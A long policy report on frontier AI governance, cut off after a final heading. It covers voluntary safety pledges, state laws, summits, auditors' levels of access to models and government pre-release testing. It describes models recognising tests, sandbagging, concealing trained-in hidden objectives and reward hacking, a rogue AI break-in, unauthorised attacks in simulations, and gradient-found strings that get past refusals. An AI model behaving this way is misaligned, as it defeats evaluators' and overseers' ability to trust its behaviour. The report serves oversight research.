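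The first group's high average also does not show that Seoul made those companies safer. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before Seoul. Companies that already took safety seriously had the least to lose by signing. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the White House pledges, where the first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second 45%. They suspect the early signers' practices were already closer to the promises.

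The pledge probably caused some companies to publish. The other nine frameworks all appeared between the Seoul summit and March 2025, and no other signatory published one during the rest of that year. That timing suggests that the deadline mattered and that pressure faded once it had passed. Amazon, Microsoft and Naver might not have published a framework at all without the Seoul pledge, and critics can now quote those documents. It is much harder to find a model that a company held back because of the pledge.

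### Promises that companies later loosened

Companies have retreated most clearly from the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text because it has no exception for competition.

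Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. METR's *Published company policies* traces the policy through nine versions. Anthropic removed the core commitment to pause in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it could not bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead".

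Karnofsky's account describes a real defect in if-then promises. If a test result would halt a company's most valuable project, the people running the test have a reason to hope for a different result. Anthropic removed the penalty for an honest answer, but in doing so it also removed the main protection. Having outsiders run the test would have dealt with the same problem while weakening safety less, provided the company could not choose lenient evaluators.

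Companies sometimes restrict a model even when no law requires it. Anthropic, for example, limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks. But voluntary restraint seems more dependable when a company can keep selling something else than when it would have to stop work while its rivals continue.

### The case for voluntary texts

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed. Companies agreed to the Seoul commitments after probably a few weeks of negotiation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. California enacted a law in September 2025, after its governor had vetoed an earlier bill. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December.

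Voluntary agreements can also include companies that no single legislature could regulate. Developers from the United States, China, France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed the Seoul commitments. Voluntary agreements can also go further than lawmakers are willing to. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms covering training and internal use. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

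The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can become law. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including the Seoul commitments, six state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. A company that has already published a framework cannot credibly tell legislators that writing one is impossible. Voluntary promises also let lawmakers see what works before they write it into law.

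### The case against them

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have voluntarily done some of this checking, but they have no right to see companies' internal records. A company that breaks its word risks bad publicity only if someone notices.

The promises are also weakest when they matter most. A developer gives up nothing by pledging to pause while its models are harmless, but a model powerful enough to reach the threshold is also valuable, so keeping the pledge then means giving up a lot. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its central commitment nineteen months later. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even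 as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The argument that promises become law also has a weakness, because legislators tend to copy what companies already do, including the parts that don't work. They turned the promise to publish a framework into a legal duty, but let companies decide what the framework contains.

### What happened when California made frameworks compulsory?

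Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. These large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds, security for unreleased weights and use of outside assessors.

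The companies must also comply with their frameworks, which is the main difference from the Seoul commitments. A company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about its compliance, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to impose the fine, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The first dispute came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or hiding their abilities, and the Midas Project alleged that the company had not put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no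 definitive test for such independence, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

Under the Seoul commitments, the dispute would have ended with an exchange of statements. Under SB 53, the attorney general can investigate, though the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that it said showed compliance. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vaguer framework is harder to violate.

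Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that legal deadlines do discourage firm promises. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises therefore stayed voluntary, and the company was free to drop the pause two months later. But the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so the deadlines also seem to improve the documents in some ways.

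The July break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test of SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. The state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an AI can escape its developer's control without causing nearly that much harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the original.

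Because its threshold was wrong, the binding rule did not produce a report of the kind of incident that alarmed world leaders that summer. A voluntary rule would hardly have done better, but legislators can correct a binding rule's threshold, and every covered company would then have to follow it.

### New York, Illinois and the missing outside check

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Its drafters included a duty to use outside evaluators, then removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators also added and then removed such a duty, so developers there only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois went further in 2026 by passing a law that requires third-party assessment, according to CSIS.

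That difference matters more than the number of hours. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent" when safety requires demonstrated capability and verified compliance. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is more favourable. They argue that an early rule may lock in a bad method, while a late one may leave people exposed. A law that makes companies produce evidence can inform better rules later. But they too want California to strengthen its means of evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

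Gallagher warns that auditing won't help much if the framework being audited has little substance, and suggests accountancy as a model. In the United States, an independent board under a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, rather than the companies themselves. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has responded to demands for stricter laws by arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. An expert board would address much of that concern because it could revise its standards without waiting for a legislature, but it would need to stay independent of the companies that employ most of the experts.

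According to Brookings, another Washington think tank, California's SB 53 works as a national standard because most major AI companies operate there and are unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws that it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court. Replacing these state laws with a weaker federal one would remove the most direct way to turn the Seoul promises into enforceable duties.

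### Could the summits keep track of promises?

Velasco and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, want to give the summit series a formal structure. They identify five things to settle: who hosts, what kind of secretariat supports the meetings, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often the meetings happen. Several of the same researchers had made more specific suggestions a few weeks before the Paris summit. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, proposed that:

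- the series should concentrate on the safety of advanced AI, which no other international forum covered exclusively
- a leading AI country and another country should host each summit together
- governments should choose hosts two summits ahead
- companies should report at each summit on how they are carrying out their commitments

Governments have mostly done the opposite, widening the agenda at Paris and New Delhi. Dennis and colleagues thought a gap of six to nine months might suit the pace of AI, but the New Delhi summit came twelve months after Paris, and Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi. Summits held a year or more apart can't respond to models that change every few weeks, so a permanent secretariat would have to do the work in between.

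Regular progress reports would be the easiest reform to adopt. The host could publish a table showing which of the eight Seoul undertakings each company has met, with the evidence. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies report within six months of making a promise. No government would need to accept a new legal duty, and any refusal to take part would be visible. But the table would depend on what companies chose to disclose unless evaluators could check it.

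Writing for RUSI after the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued against trying to return the broad summits to safety. He wanted a separate process on security risks, run with technical experts, and thought Washington would accept a narrower agenda more easily. It could begin by addressing attacks by criminals and other non-state groups, since the United States, China and Britain all have extensive infrastructure to protect. Countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could help bring them together.

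This is more realistic than hoping for another summit like Bletchley, but a narrow agenda does not guarantee American support. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the Paris statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign. He suggested that a major incident might make cooperation easier, but when one occurred in the summer of 2026, the American government responded with a voluntary domestic accord.

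### Would a treaty or an international body do better?

A treaty could hold every leading developer to the same threshold and so fix the problem Karnofsky and Kaplan described. An international body could check compliance, as CeSIA and the leaders behind the Call for Control have proposed. Companies have also said they might accept something like this. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for being able to pause or slow development.

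According to the Future of Life Institute, however, they would pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. They did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

The main objection to both a treaty and a reformed summit is that neither can work without the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues warned that without them the summits risked becoming "a largely empty exercise". A treaty that they did not join would leave out most of the leading developers. But waiting for everyone to join could keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have signed it but still not ratified it.

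The objection is right about a global halt, which would fail if either the United States or China carried on. It is weaker against more limited measures. Other countries can agree on tests, develop ways to verify compliance and set conditions for selling AI in their markets, which would give a wider treaty a starting point. The United States and China could also each bind their own developers under domestic law. Each would still want proof that the other was enforcing its rules, and inspectors could provide that only if both governments let them examine the models.

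## What can researchers learn at each level of access to a model?

Someone with an ordinary account can find failures in a model but can't rule them out. With deeper access, researchers can test a version without safeguards to see what the model could do for a determined criminal, fine-tune it to bring out abilities that prompting misses, and use the weights to look for signs of deception inside it. Company records show how the developer built, tested and used the model. Even so, auditors in a 2025 experiment who could both train the models and examine their internal activity misjudged three out of five. Researchers can do most of this work without taking a copy of the weights.

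### How the argument began

By 2023, OpenAI and Google were keeping the weights of their leading models private, and outsiders could use the models only through online services. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined how this limited researchers by analysing 66 papers on AI safety and interviewing 12 researchers. In 26 of the 37 papers from companies, the researchers had studied models whose internals they could examine as staff. The same was true of only one of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project went ahead.

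Bucknall and Trager recommended *structured access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and researchers work on it through a controlled interface. Each researcher would get only as much access as the project needs.

A few months later, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *Black-box access* only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box access* lets an auditor inspect or modify the weights and internal activity, and *grey-box access* allows part of that. Casper and colleagues added *outside-the-box access*, which covers the code, data and documents surrounding a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more modestly that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it is still an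 open question which audits need more. Later experiments give some support to both positions.

### The public product

Anyone who pays for a model can test it as customers use it, with every filter in place. This suits questions about the product itself, such as whether it invents sources, treats some users worse than others or has safeguards that a known trick can bypass. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users may also see behaviour that never comes up in a controlled test.

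But if the product refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results for a firm conclusion, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). By the time a tester finds a danger, the product is already on the market. If the developer then updates the model, nobody can repeat the test on the old version.

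The developer takes little extra risk, because a tester gets only what other customers have. That access still carries some risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can extract training data through an API, the connection that lets a program send requests to a model automatically. API users can also *distil* the model, which means training another one on its answers.

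### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, looking for a dangerous behaviour, and never sees it. If the behaviour occurs at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

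| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Cases at that rate in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may well be zero, but a thousand clean runs let the tester rule out only rates above 0.3%, at which all the runs would come out clean less than one time in twenty. A 0.3% rate may be acceptable for rude replies, but 30,000 cases of usable instructions for making a pathogen would be a disaster. Testers can rule out lower rates by doing more runs, but only when runs are cheap. Three million short questions may be affordable, but three million agent tasks lasting several hours each are not.

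The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. A million test runs could miss this if nobody mentioned Anthropic. Attackers make the assumption even less realistic, because they search for the rare input that works and then reuse it. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

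### Models that recognise tests

One of those assumptions is that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Researchers have strong evidence that models can detect tests, but mixed evidence about how detection changes their behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since surpassed, so today's leading models can probably do better. *Evaluation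 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the model's internal activity.

A model that can label a record correctly may not act on that knowledge during a task. Several teams have therefore tried to change models' awareness of being tested and observe the effects, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises their results. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal signals for test awareness, and safety-related behaviour shifted by amounts and in directions that varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues tried a similar change on open-weight reasoning models and found small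 effects at most.

Some models may behave better when they recognise a test, and others may behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A tester therefore can't ignore this awareness or correct for it with a standard adjustment. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

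### A version without safeguards

Developers can give evaluators a *helpful-only* model, a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters around it. Evaluators can then measure what the model would do for someone who got past every safeguard or stole the weights. Checking the Seoul thresholds requires this measurement. Evaluators can also turn the filters back on one at a time to see how much protection each adds.

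Researchers with access to an unrestricted version of a model still need the finished product to test whether its safeguards withstand attacks. A low score on the unrestricted version is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its true ability.

The developer's main worry is misuse. An evaluator could use the unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack, and so could anyone who stole the evaluator's password.

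### Output probabilities and full reasoning text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, but users see only the token it selects. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can detect a rare answer before the model ever gives it. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of opening its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" rather than a refusal. The evaluator could read that chance directly from the probabilities, but would miss the behavior about nine times out of ten if they only sampled a thousand replies.

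This works less well for long answers. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the same instructions can be worded in countless ways, so researchers can't simply add up the risk across every wording. A model may also open with "Sure" and then write something useless.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but users often see only a summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back. It may also mention the test itself. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs when testing it for scheming. But the text is an incomplete record, since a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

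Both kinds of access make a model easier to copy. Outsiders can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and rivals can train their own models on them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study supported by Google, counts distillation as model theft. It cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have copied its models through large-scale automated querying. DeepSeek would have needed no special access to do that, so unlimited querying is a greater risk to a developer than a few evaluators with a fixed allowance.

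### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Evaluators use it to find out what a customer or a thief could turn a model into. This matters because researchers have almost entirely undone safety training with a few harmful examples. Fine-tuning may also expose sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, tested that possibility in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team built five models from the same open-weight model, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The first team trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

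The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three normal models of sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. They then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly, which is still below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

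Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because training the model before measuring it shows this whether or not the model was sandbagging.

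Taylor and colleagues point out that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models whose sandbagging arises unintentionally. But their team also trained the models specifically to fool auditors, which an honest developer would not do, and this may have made the sandbagging harder to detect. The experiment covered only five models and one team of auditors, so the score can't serve as a general error rate.

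An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to cause harm learns little about whether the unaltered model would have done so. A developer that allows fine-tuning also risks the evaluator creating a dangerous variant of the model. If the evaluator's training examples leaked, other people could use them to make similar variants.

### Weights and internal activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change to an input or to the model's internal activity would alter the output. They can use gradients to search for failures instead of guessing which inputs might cause them. This search finds weaknesses that people would almost never find by hand, such as strings of apparent gibberish that get past a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 began as strings that researchers had computed on open-weight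 models.

Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to find evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to do with black-box tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to please conservatives or liberals. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers this way.

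Researchers may be able to counteract a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals.

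How much depth is enough depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They gave them three tasks:

- **Measuring bias.** To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access.
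- **Catching a dishonest developer.** To detect when a developer had substituted the response to a different input, internal access was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** With four language models, only the first internal layer made a crucial difference. When the auditor met unfamiliar kinds of lies, seeing more layers did not always help.

The first two tasks used small, specially built classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. They do suggest that debates over "full access" can overlook differences between layers, since access to one internal layer may help an auditor far more than access to the next ten.

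Finding no problems in a model's weights doesn't prove that the model is safe. White-box access also carries the greatest security risk, because someone could steal the weights or, if allowed to edit them, plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

### Does deeper access help auditors find a hidden objective?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this directly in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a tendency towards *reward hacking*, which means pursuing whatever earns a high score instead of what people want, and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for.

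Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access did not. The API team could send prompts and study the replies, but could not look inside the model or search the data.

The result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from one model and one team with API access. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe had both the weights and the data, so its success doesn't show which mattered more. A planted objective may leave traces in the training data, and searching text is easier than interpreting weights. Unlike the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' contest, the teams also had no normal models that they could have wrongly flagged.

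Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

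The most effective extra tool was a black-box one, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, without the usual division into user and assistant. White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. One of them, which adjusted internal activity to make a model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued false leads.

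An ordinary account still isn't enough, because the tool that performed best requires control over the raw text that enters the model, which a normal chat window doesn't provide. A developer could grant that control without exposing the weights, so this may be one of the easiest ways to improve outside auditors' access.

The agent's weaknesses also affected the scores. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often ignored useful tools or misread their output. A better auditor might learn more from a model's internals. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise concludes that what automated auditors bring out of a model can depend on the background material they receive. But on the hardest models to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Deeper access gives researchers more methods to choose from, but nobody yet has one that works well on the best-concealed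 behaviours.

### Training data, earlier versions and company records

With access to training data, researchers can check whether a model saw the test questions in advance, what dangerous material it could have learned from, and whether anyone slipped in harmful examples. Without information about training, researchers can misread their results. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had not used it. Researchers can't determine what a model is able to do from the data alone, since the model may combine harmless facts in a dangerous way or fail to learn what it saw. Developers who share training data risk showing rivals how they select and clean it, and revealing private or copyrighted material.

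Researchers with access to earlier versions of a model can see when a behaviour appeared. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. An evaluator with only the finished model would have seen the high rate but not the rise. Researchers can compare versions to find which stage of training to investigate, though the comparison doesn't prove the cause. An early version may lack safeguards, in which case the developer needs to protect it as carefully as the final model.

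Internal test reports let outsiders check whether a company has published a fair selection of its results. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers may report only the scores they got with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed those safeguards. Companies can disclose anything from a yes-or-no assurance about their results to the full reports and transcripts. Fuller disclosure would make a leak more useful to attackers, because the reports describe weaknesses that the company may not have fixed.

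Records of internal use show what a model did before the public could use it and how staff responded, but researchers need further tests to learn what it would do next time. Goyal and colleagues note that METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices on the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved. Records of internal use are probably the most awkward for a company to share, because they may contain trade secrets or evidence of negligence.

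### Depth without handing over the weights

In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as a case of accidental exposure. Developers can avoid repeating it by having researchers work on the model where it is hosted instead of sending them copies.

With a **remote interface**, the model stays on the developer's servers. A researcher sends a program, such as one that trains a lie detector on the model's internal activity, and receives the results. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access* if the interface can run any white-box analysis but never lets the researcher copy the weights. In one variation, researchers write their program using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs it on the real model and data.

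Deciding which results may leave the server is the hard part. Some calculations that look harmless would let a researcher reconstruct the weights, so a developer has good reason to refuse some requests. But it could also refuse a request because the answer might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over refusals.

**Secure rooms.** Researchers work on the developer's computers in a guarded room, where they can't connect their own devices and the system records every file they open. They can examine the weights freely and follow up on anything odd more quickly than they could through an interface. There is a precedent in nuclear inspectors, who already work on site in an industry with dangerous secrets. The drawbacks are the cost of travel and the developer's control over the building.

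**Longer on-site work.** Researchers who spend weeks at a company can also question staff and read documents that the company won't send outside. Security systems can't erase what they remember, so an evaluator who visits several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of this, because developers regularly hire one another's researchers. Confidentiality agreements already cover employees and could cover evaluators too.

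Cryptographic methods might eventually let outsiders verify facts about a model without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues judge that the methods must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

Hurel and colleagues warn against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. A stolen password, or an account the developer forgot to close, can create a security risk at any level of access. They recommend giving each evaluator only the permissions the task requires, for a limited time. A company that follows this advice can give access to one part of a model without opening the rest, which weakens the case for refusing deeper access altogether.

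Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to what is new about a model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in capability. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The length of access also matters, because evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to reuse existing tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

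Goyal and colleagues add that extra queries or computing power can sometimes make up for shallower access, so researchers could accept shallower access in exchange for more of either, if the developer agrees. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues described outside access to model internals, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

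## Can governments test the most advanced models before release?

Governments can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees, and in 2026 the American government began to influence which foreign testers got access. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get early access to several new models in September, but regained it in October. In November it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found that the model could break into a hardened company network without human help. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and fine companies that refuse, but some lawyers argue that this power doesn't cover testing before release.

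### What Bletchley left voluntary

The arrangement dates from the smaller session on the second day of the Bletchley summit. Companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models, covering risks to national security, safety and society. Governments planned to develop their own ability to test, depending on their circumstances. They also planned to share results with other countries in which a model would be used, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

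The participants did not settle which models a company had to submit, how early, or for how long. They did not say whether testers would get a version without safeguards. No government gained the right to delay a release. Companies had no duty to act on a bad result and could stop taking part.

For about a year, the arrangement produced little that the public could read. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its publications, lists a first joint British and American pre-deployment evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. A second, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December.

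### How the institutes get access

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025.

In return, the institute finds weaknesses that companies can fix before a model is in wide use, and its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Government specialists may also have information about weapons that a company could not lawfully hold. The institute sometimes has far more access than an ordinary account gives. In 2025 it examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, and in 2026 it attacked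 the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. It also works through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. But the same department can restrict exports of a model, so an American company has more reason to satisfy its own government than the British one.

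The public record gives some reason to doubt that Britain's institute has gone easy on the companies whose goodwill it depends on for access to models. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Six weeks later OpenAI still let the institute test the next version. However, outsiders can't tell what the institute chose not to publish.

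### What the network of institutes does

In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Removing "safety" fits the American government's dislike of the word, but the new name also describes the work fairly well, because members mostly try to agree on how to measure things.

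They do this partly through joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare their results. Results may differ because of the wording of a prompt, the language or the way the scorer judged an answer, and the institutes need to find such causes before they can trust each other's findings. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, and the second covered ten languages. The third, reported in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

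The network does not give its members access to unreleased models. Kenya, for example, can help design a test, but the developer decides whether Kenya may run it on a model before release. Two members can agree to share more than the rest do, as Britain and the United States did in April 2024 in a deal that covered research, staff and access to models.

### The June order

The first sign that governments could take access away came from the United States. Anthropic had given about 200 organisations, including the US government, a preview of its Mythos model because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic then released newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to both after finding weaknesses in the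 safeguards meant to prevent misuse.

The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, perhaps because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of the preview kept their access, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. ENISA helps protect European networks, so the order shut out a public body with an obvious defensive use for the model.

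Two weeks later the US government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and it later lifted the restrictions. Its stated reason for imposing them was legitimate, since a government may want a powerful hacking tool taken offline until the developer fixes safeguards that users can bypass. But restricting access by nationality is a crude way to do that, because an American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign one.

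In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use new frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The story, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

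### Why Britain missed the September models

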